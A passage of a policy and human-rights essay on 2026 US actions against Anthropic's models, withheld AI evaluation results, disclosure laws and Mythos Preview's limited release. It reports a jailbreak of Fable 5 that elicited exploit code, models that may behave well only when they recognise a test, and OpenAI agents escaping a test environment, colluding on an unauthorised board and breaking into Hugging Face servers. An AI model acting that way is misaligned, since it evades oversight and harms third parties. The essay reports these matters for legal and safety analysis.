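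Accounts of when the shutdown ended differ by a day because the order was lifted before access returned. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) gives 30 June for both events. The order lasted 18 days, and the public went without Fable 5 for about a day longer.

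No ruling in Legion's case seems to have been reported. The withdrawal gave Legion most of what it wanted, and a court might well dismiss such a case as moot. But American courts can still hear a challenge to a withdrawn measure if the government might repeat it, which is a real possibility here. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

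### Whose rights the order affected

The order was addressed to Anthropic, but the company's claim to free expression is fairly weak. A developer that runs a hosted model sells a service that answers questions. It does not publish its weights or research, and it does not choose the individual answers. Anthropic's foreign researchers have a better claim, because they lost access to the model they were studying. But that claim rests mainly on the right to science under the ICESCR, which the United States has not ratified.

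Users have a stronger claim, because Article 19 of the ICCPR protects seeking and receiving information, and someone who asks a model about a contract or a disease is doing that. In General Comment 34, the UN Human Rights Committee applies the article to websites, search engines and similar systems. The Committee accepts restrictions on specific content but generally rejects bans on a whole site or system. The digital rights group EFF, which represented Daniel Bernstein in the encryption case, argues that freedom of expression requires access to software tools such as these models.

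However, a hosted model can write and run programs as well as supply information, and the objection that a padlock is not speech applies to that use. Its replies also don't come from a person. The comparison with a search engine justifies protecting questions and answers, but a state should have more freedom to limit what a model does on a user's behalf.

Legion relied mainly on contract and statute rather than free expression. It claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has excluded from the president's emergency power over foreign trade. That exclusion protects the free flow of information across borders, so this argument is close to a free-expression argument.

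Legion's developers in Canada, like Fouchier in Rotterdam, would have had trouble showing that the ICCPR bound the United States to respect their rights. Users in the United States, whether citizens or foreigners, did not have that problem. They could still use other capable models, which made their loss less serious but did not remove their right to object.

### Why lawyers doubt that using a model is an export

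American export rules let the bureau notify a single company privately in writing that it needs a licence for something that did not need one before. This notice, known as an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately, with no chance for public comment. The government had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the use of section 744.22 some factual basis. But Lutnick used a rule about particular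 countries to bar a Canadian programmer as well as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown calls this worldwide reach "without precedent".

More fundamentally, Anthropic may not have been exporting anything, since the weights never left its servers. For foreigners inside the United States, the government has to rely on the rule on "deemed exports", which also complicated the plan to share the H5N1 details and applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The rules even allow a company in the United States to give a foreigner a program's object code, although an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code, and someone typing questions into Fable 5 sees neither kind of code.

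The bureau had also told companies, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that it did not consider remote use of cloud software an export. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote his letter, and there would be little need for it if the bureau already had that power.

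One argument the government could make rests on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese companies of this. If training on enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access to the model gives away some of the technology. But according to the Harvard essay, the same is true of object code, which the rules exempt.

Rozenshtein (2026) gives the other answer in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishing between control of a model's weights, control of its answers and control of any use of it. Controlling the weights would be easiest to justify but would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, because ordinary users never receive them. Controlling the answers is more promising, because the rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberweapon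 might therefore count as an export even if the model does not. To block every use on that ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible", but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter. In it, Lutnick named the two models as the controlled items and did not mention particular answers, so the letter gives little support to the theory that would have helped him most. Legion also argued that Congress must clearly authorise a power of this importance, under the same doctrine that would prevent an agency from classifying AI research on its own. A group of legislators had raised similar doubts on 18 June, when they asked Lutnick about a "significant new application" of export law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier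 Model Export Controls*, 2026).

### Security or retaliation?

When Lutnick sent his letter, Anthropic had been in open conflict with the Pentagon for months. The company had refused to let the military use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and Amodei publicly explained the refusal on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage military systems.

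Some critics saw the June order as a continuation of the government's dispute with Anthropic. Hegseth celebrated it as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, observed that the government put no similar control on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although the technique that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards also worked on it.

Anthropic won its lawsuit over the February and March measures on 27 August. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum. The official who wrote it complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and warned that the company might disable its model during a military operation,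 but Anthropic has no access to a model once the military is running it. The day after the designation became final, the same official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. The judge concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

The ruling makes it reasonable to suspect the June order, because it shows that senior officials had used national security as a pretext to punish Anthropic only three months earlier. The Commerce Department was one of the defendants because its offices had removed Anthropic's products after the president's instruction.

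But the judge was not deciding why Lutnick acted in June, and the kinds of evidence that persuaded the judge point to the opposite conclusion in Lutnick's case. The Pentagon acted one day after Amodei's public statement, and Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology in the order itself. Lutnick acted within about a day of a report of a security flaw, and his letter contained no such attack. He also withdrew the order once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. The ruling records that in April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on an earlier Mythos model. OpenAI was under pressure too, and limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request.

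Litigation over the Pentagon's conduct continued after the August ruling. In late September, a divided appeals court panel in Washington decided a related case for the government, holding that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic asked the court in October to reconsider.

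Officials may well have had mixed motives. Those who already distrusted Anthropic may have believed a report about its model too readily and been less patient with the company than with others. That would be a reason to examine their evidence more closely, but it would not make their fear of cyberattacks insincere.

### Two accounts of the trigger

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had assigned researchers to test Fable 5, and they found a way past its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Kessler later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call", but he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

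David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's side, saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the bypass and that it gave users a working cyberweapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks said the export order was a last resort and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

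Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order. The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said a demonstration had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass.

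By 30 June Anthropic had studied Amazon's report and disclosed that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Its first statement had not mentioned this. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

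If those tests are right, the marginal risk from the behaviour described in the report was close to zero, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but outsiders with the report could repeat the tests. A security researcher who had read the findings told reporters that Amazon's staff were only "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

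The tests do not fully resolve the government's concern. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, so bypassing the safeguards might have given users abilities that no other public model had. Anthropic replies that the bypass was narrow. After thousands of hours of testing, nobody had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company had warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually. A cautious official could take that warning as a reason to act at the first sign of trouble, but the same reasoning would apply to every advanced model, since Anthropic doubts that any developer can make one fully resistant to bypasses.

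Critics also argued that the order could not contain the danger. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, cites British government tests in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. That comparison is weak evidence, because a difference of one success in ten attempts is small and Mythos Preview was an older model than the two Lutnick restricted. His better example is that Chinese companies released strong open models in the same week. One of them, Z.ai, advertised its model by promising access that no border could interrupt, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026). Krikorian accepts that the order may have gained some time.

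The government could have settled much of this by publishing its assessment with the technique removed. Kessler said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" but that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did the assessing. Anthropic says researchers at that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, the order is hard to reconcile with the view of the government's own testers. However, only Anthropic has reported that view, and it did so while repairing its relations with the government.

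### Shutting out foreigners, and everyone else

Nationality was a poor guide to who was dangerous. The export rules treat anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign. The order therefore cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, but would have let an American criminal keep using them. An American could also have passed the models' answers to anyone abroad. R Street points out that users did not give their nationality when they signed up and could easily disguise their location.

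The order covered only Anthropic, and many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. Graylin and Rosenwasser therefore overstate its reach when they say it locked most American AI engineers out of their own companies' models because up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born. But Rozenshtein was right to worry that the order might exclude some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

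The state is responsible for Americans losing access, even though Lutnick did not order Anthropic to cut them off and the government could say that the company chose to. When a rule depends on nationality, takes effect on a Friday evening and carries criminal penalties, a company that does not know who its users are has no safe way to comply except by cutting off Americans too.

The loudest protests were about the loss to people who defend computer systems. More than 80 security specialists signed an open letter calling the shutdown reckless. Krikorian reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 bugs in a single Firefox release. By late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had repaired only 97 of those flaws. Those figures suggest that a shortage of people to make repairs was holding defenders back more than a lack of tools. The order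 did not cover Mythos Preview, so a few weeks without its successor probably did limited damage.

The critics' arguments also conflict, because if attackers could get the same help from other models, so could defenders. The complaint that the order hurt defenders is strongest for Mythos 5, because no public model matched it and Anthropic had already vetted its users. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards did not justify taking Mythos 5 away from those users, since Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to begin with. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allied countries whose cyber defences suffered from the loss.

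Anthropic got no formal notice or hearing. An ordinary licence application can go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter does not need their approval, and none of them reviewed this one. In the Pentagon case, the judge accepted that a real emergency can justify acting first and hearing objections later. The government had not shown one there, and Anthropic could have cleared up the Pentagon's technical misunderstanding if anyone had asked. A reported flaw in a model already in public use is much stronger grounds for urgency than a contract dispute. If Sacks is right that officials first asked for a repair, Anthropic also had some warning. But the order came about 24 hours after Amazon's report, and the supposed emergency does not explain why Anthropic got no written reasons in the following days.

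Anthropic eventually solved the problem with a fairly modest change, a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. Rasser proposes matching the response to the danger. A narrow bypass would lead to a repair and monitoring, a moderate danger would lead to narrower access and closer record-keeping, and only a serious danger would lead to a temporary restriction. For an acute threat, an independent agency would check the claim within 72 hours, and any emergency order would need written findings within 30 days.

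The government could have offered a licence on condition that Anthropic made the repair, even if, as it might argue, export law let it demand a licence but not a repair. Under the ICCPR, a gap in a state's own law does not excuse a harsher measure. Anthropic's alleged refusal to act voluntarily would have been a good reason to set a binding deadline. Amodei had argued that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protections against arbitrary decisions.

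### Judging the order

The order fails the legality test. The Strasbourg court allows states to apply general laws to new situations, as it did in *Spycatcher*, but here the bureau had told companies in published opinions that remote use was not an export. Ten days before the letter, the president had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models. Developers had no published standard for when they might lose the right to serve foreign users, and the public learned the terms only because Bloomberg obtained the letter. Even if an American court accepted Rozenshtein's theory, officials who could issue such orders to any company by private letter, without giving reasons, would have almost unlimited discretion.

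The order's stated aim, keeping cyberattack tools from hostile intelligence services, is legitimate. The public record is not enough to judge whether it was the only aim, though the timing and the terms on which Lutnick lifted the order suggest that the security concern was genuine.

Pausing Fable 5 for a few days while officials checked Amazon's report could have met the necessity test, because they did not yet know how far the bypass reached. The order as issued fails that test because the state must prove a specific threat, and the government has published nothing to rebut Anthropic's finding that much weaker models could do the same things. For Mythos 5, the government has not even alleged a threat connected with the vetted users it cut off.

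The order was also disproportionate. The government could have given Anthropic three days to block the technique and required it to send all of Fable 5's cybersecurity requests to an older model in the meantime. Lawyers, doctors and programmers in every country could then have kept using Fable 5 for everything else.

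## Evaluation results withheld by governments and companies

The US government never published the assessment behind its June 2026 order against Fable 5, so outsiders had to rely mostly on tests that Anthropic ran on its own product. Outsiders tend to be in this position because developers and governments run most of the serious capability evaluations and decide how much of the results to release.

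### Test materials and findings

Suppose a laboratory tests whether a model can help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. The testers write questions about the hardest steps, find a prompt that gets past the model's refusals, and record its answers. These materials could help an attacker directly, because the questions show where beginners go wrong, the prompt gets the model to answer, and each correct answer explains part of the process. The evaluation also produces findings, such as how often the model was right, whether it helped more than an internet search, and whether its safeguards held.

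A state can usually justify withholding the test materials, because it can point to a particular answer and explain what a reader could do with it. Findings are much harder to withhold lawfully. Nobody could learn how to grow a virus from a report that a model raised beginners' success rate from 10 to 40 per cent, so a government would struggle to show the "direct and immediate connection" to a threat that the UN Human Rights Committee requires. Withholding the findings also does more harm to freedom of expression, because people lose very little without the test materials but need the success rate to judge the risk they live with and whether to vote for stricter laws.

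Some findings help attackers. If a report shows that one model is far better than the rest at breaking into power grids, a criminal learns which model to use. If the model is hosted, the developer can repair its safeguards first and publish the finding a few weeks later. Nobody can repair the safeguards on downloaded copies of an open-weight model. But attackers can test those copies themselves, so they learn less from publication than everyone else does.

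### The right to information that a state holds

Withholding evaluation results restricts a right only if someone is entitled to them. The Human Rights Committee reads Article 19(2) of the ICCPR, on seeking and receiving information, as including a right of access to records that public bodies hold. In *Toktakunov v. Kyrgyzstan* (2011), a legal consultant asked the justice ministry how many people were under sentence of death, and the ministry refused because the figures were classified. The committee found a violation. It held that the consultant did not need a personal interest in the figures, and that the state had to either release them or justify its refusal under the tests that apply to other restrictions on expression, so classifying a document does not by itself justify withholding it.

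The European Court of Human Rights took longer to accept such a right, partly because Article 10 of the European Convention mentions receiving and imparting information but not seeking it. *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016) concerned a human rights group that suspected the police of giving most public defender work to the same few lawyers. The group asked police departments for the lawyers' names and the number of cases each had received. Two departments refused, and the Hungarian courts upheld the refusals because they regarded the names as personal data. The European Court found a violation of Article 10 by fifteen votes to two.

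The judges held that a right to state information can arise when someone needs the information to exercise their own freedom of expression, but they did not recognise a general right to it. They consider the purpose of the request, the public interest in the information, whether the applicant is a watchdog such as a journalist, campaign group or researcher, and whether the information is "ready and available". A newspaper would meet these criteria fairly easily if it asked for a finished evaluation of a widely used model, but not if it asked a government to run a new one.

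Paragraph 17 of General Comment 25 includes a rule against discrimination in providing information about the risks of technology. That rule is a reason for a government not to brief only a few chosen companies, although the rule does not bind the United States.

The applicants in *Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998) lived in Manfredonia, about a kilometre from a chemical factory where an accident in 1976 had put 150 people in hospital with arsenic poisoning. The Strasbourg court held that Italy had breached their right to private and family life by not giving them essential information about the risks of staying. AI users could not easily win a case on this ground, since the danger to any one of them is much less direct. But they need evaluation findings, though not the test questions, to assess their risk, just as the applicants needed information about the factory.

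### The classified benchmark and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order requires agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention sharing them with the public.

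The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and would help choose those partners. The order does not make the framework classified. The administration finished it by the August deadline but did not publish it. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), an official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that officials went over it with invited companies at meetings on 4 August. Other companies, researchers and allied governments had to guess at its contents.

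On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework's text, the terms for taking part, the names of the participants and the programme's legal basis. It did not request the benchmark or the thresholds. It sued four agencies on 1 September. It argued that courts cannot review rules they cannot see, and that new models would keep passing through the process while the case went on. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) adds that the administration has already retaliated against an AI company, so the public has good reason to check how it chooses which firms get early access.

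The government responded quickly at first, handing over 132 pages by mid-September, although Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought they revealed the framework only "very partly". That month the two sides also reached an agreement about the key documents, but the administration then declined to produce them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. In a letter of 30 October, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found and said it could not separate any part for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter.

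| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, privileged communications |
| Draft executive order of 24 May 2026, covering legal authority | 7 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

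The government's case for withholding the framework looks weak. The national security exemption covers only classified records, so either the official was wrong in August or someone classified the framework afterwards. The privilege for internal deliberations protects discussion before a decision, but the framework is the decision itself. A separate privilege for presidential communications can cover finished documents, but withholding the text from the public is hard to justify when, according to Protect Democracy, AI companies have already received it.

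The government has a better reason to withhold the trusted partners' names, because a list of organisations with early access to powerful hacking models would interest foreign spies. But it could publish the criteria for choosing them and say how many are banks, hospitals or software companies. It also has a fair claim to keep its lawyers' advice private, but it could name the law it relies on without releasing a draft order.

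Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by early November. Protect Democracy has at least received an answer, while many requesters wait a long time for one. The backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process a simple request, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. AI companies release new models every few weeks or months, so an evaluation released after such a delay may describe a model few people still use.

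### Evaluations that a government finished but did not release

The US standards institute, NIST, wrote but never published a report on a red-teaming exercise it helped run in October 2024. Over two days at a security conference in Virginia, a few dozen researchers attacked AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave, for example by leaking personal data. They also found that parts of NIST's own guidance on AI risk were too vague to use. *Wired* magazine revealed in August 2025 that the report had gone unpublished, and its anonymous sources said that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

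If those sources are right, the report was withheld for reasons unrelated to the risk of helping attackers. A delay may have been justified for some of the 139 techniques while companies repaired their products, but not for the criticism of NIST's guidance, which would have helped companies that were using the guidance.

Governments have shown that they can publish findings without revealing their tests. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly reported their findings from pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

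### What Anthropic's outside reviewers could read

Companies hold most evaluation results, and readers of a company's public report cannot tell how much the missing parts would change their view. A few reviews of Anthropic's models give some idea, because the reviewers read material withheld from the public.

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in redacted form in August. The company argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined this argument using the company's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they thought that Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable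 enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic monitors how its models behave inside the company, but some of the evidence on this monitoring appeared only in the internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. The reviewers were still able to publish their conclusion. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it redacted nothing.

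Anthropic removed much more from a second assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it did so because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason may be sincere, because a faster race could be dangerous, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

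The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also differed in tone. The public one described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out its doubt, which mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

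METR has developed some useful habits for dealing with redactions. For the November assessments, it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no other redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers read the full text and judged the redactions themselves. By contrast, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the non-public evidence out of its February report, though it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

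Anthropic agreed to all these reviews voluntarily and could set different terms next time. Human rights law does not require a private company to disclose its records, because the right of access applies to information that public bodies hold. A state can, however, require companies to publish their results or send them to a public body.

### Laws that require publication but allow redaction

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results. They may redact whatever is "necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, unless doing so would reveal what the redaction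 is meant to protect, and keep the full text for five years.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 let developers withhold information on similar grounds: trade secrets, public safety, privacy and protection under other laws. It also let the state attorney general and the homeland security division request a nearly unredacted copy of a developer's safety plan. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law and created an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The act takes effect in January 2027.

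The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks them to disclose more to officials than to the public. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports when needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The EU's AI Office receives the full reports, except anything that national security law requires the company to withhold.

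California's law uses the word "necessary", as human rights law does, but the developer decides what is necessary, and no official routinely compares the redacted and unredacted versions. The attorney general can sue over a violation, with penalties of up to $1 million, but would first have to suspect that a passage had been improperly redacted. The EU arrangement is better in this respect because the AI Office can see what the public summary omits, but the code gives readers no way to challenge an omission.

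None of these rules is a proportionality test, because none requires weighing the public's need to know against the reason for secrecy. A trade secret stays secret under SB 53 even if it is the best evidence that a model is dangerous. The EU's general law on access to documents comes closer to a proportionality test. Anyone living in the EU can ask for a document that the Commission holds, and the Commission must release commercially sensitive material if there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". However, applicants rarely win on that ground, and the exception for public security doesn't require weighing the public interest at all.

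SB 53 also restricts public access to some risk information. Developers must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and the act exempts these summaries from California's public records law. The legislature reasoned that they might contain information that could threaten public safety. Some will, but the exemption covers all of them, including a bare statement that the risk has risen. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymized annual report on safety incidents. The act requires nothing similar for the summaries, although they cover the models that outsiders know least about.

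### Would publication teach attackers or models to beat the tests?

Officials and companies reasonably worry that publishing an evaluation can stop it from working. A developer could train a model on the questions so that it scores well without being any safer. A model might also learn from published material what a test looks like, and behave well only when it recognises one. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its *Risk Report* that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

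This is a strong argument for keeping test questions private, including those in the classified benchmark. It is a much weaker argument for withholding scores, because a report that one model passed 60 per cent of a hacking test gives a later model no information about the tasks. Testers can also publish a sample of harmless questions and keep the rest private, or write questions about related but safe knowledge. The 2024 WMDP benchmark took the second approach for biology, chemistry and hacking, and sensitive questions were removed before its release.

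Detailed findings about failures are a harder case, because an account of how a model got past its safeguards could help a later attacker or model. Companies sometimes publish such findings anyway. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the website that hosts AI models. About six weeks later OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on why its safeguards had failed and how it planned to fix them. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, published their own analysis the same day. According to Protect Democracy, they used about 1,300 transcripts to work out that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that some 700 had joined the attack. If companies can publish that much about a real break-in, a government will find it hard to argue that the results of a routine test are too dangerous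 to publish.

Secrecy also makes tests worse, because outsiders cannot look for mistakes in them as they did in the program that checked Google's secret circuits. The NSA's benchmark may contain mistakes too, such as a threshold that is too low or tasks that measure the wrong skill. If vetted outside researchers had access to the questions, they could check for such mistakes without making the questions public.

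### How the refusals fare

Keeping the NSA's test questions secret would pass all four legal tests, provided the government lets some independent experts examine them. The exemption for classified records is in a public statute, the aim is legitimate, and publishing the questions would ruin the benchmark and might reveal what the agency knows about hacking. Withholding a model's results would need a separate justification. Delaying publication while the developer repaired a fault could be necessary and proportionate, but permanently refusing to state how dangerous a public model is would probably be neither.

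No one can judge whether the refusal to release the framework meets the legality test until a court decides whether officials classified it properly. National security is a legitimate aim. On the public record, the refusal fails the necessity test because the government has predicted "grave damage" without identifying what in the seven pages would cause it. The refusal is also disproportionate, since officials could have removed the sensitive passages and released the rest. Withholding the trusted partners' names would probably pass all four tests, but withholding the criteria for choosing them is disproportionate.

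The unpublished NIST report is a less clear violation because the duty under General Comment 34 to publish information of public interest is looser than the duty to answer a request. If someone asked for the report and NIST refused in order to avoid political trouble, the refusal would fail the legitimate aim test, regardless of the other tests. NIST might still be justified in withholding a few of the attack techniques.

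Anthropic's redactions were not a restriction under human rights law, because no state ordered them. California's records exemption is a restriction, because the ICCPR applies to every part of a federal state. The exemption passes the legality test and has a legitimate aim. It is necessary for summaries that describe a weakness that has not been fixed, but it is disproportionate as a blanket rule, because the emergency office could remove the dangerous details and disclose the level of risk.

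## Models held back by their developers, alone or at a government's request

Companies make most decisions to withhold AI, and such a decision counts as a restriction under human rights law only if officials in effect made it for them. In April 2026, Anthropic chose to give its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in much the same way, but at the US government's request.

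### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was too good at breaking into software. It gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their own systems first. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

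Finding a flaw and writing an exploit, the code that turns the flaw into an attack, are separate skills. Anthropic was more worried about exploits, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had written working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete attack by morning.

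Outsiders could not check most of this in April. Developers had yet to fix over 99 per cent of the flaws, so Anthropic kept the details secret, and Carlini and colleagues conceded that some of their claims were hard to verify. They published hashes of some of the withheld documents. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if anyone alters the text, so readers could later confirm that Anthropic had the findings in April.

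A May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported on 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, found that about 91 per cent were real but only 62 per cent were high or critical. The model's ratings overstated severity more often than Anthropic's first, much smaller sample had suggested, but the reviewers still confirmed more than a thousand serious flaws.

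The main technical criticism came from Stanislav Fort, whose company sells a system for finding such flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he reported giving eight small, cheap models the piece of code containing one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and all eight spotted it. His test was much easier than Mythos Preview's task, which included working out where to look. When he later tried six models on the repaired code, only one reliably recognised that it was safe.

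*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, weighs the public evidence on both skills and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits. Its lead in finding flaws is less clear, because Anthropic had spent so much on searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it outdid earlier tools. These criticisms weaken Anthropic's publicity more than its decision to limit the model's release, since the main reason for the limit was the model's ability to write exploits.

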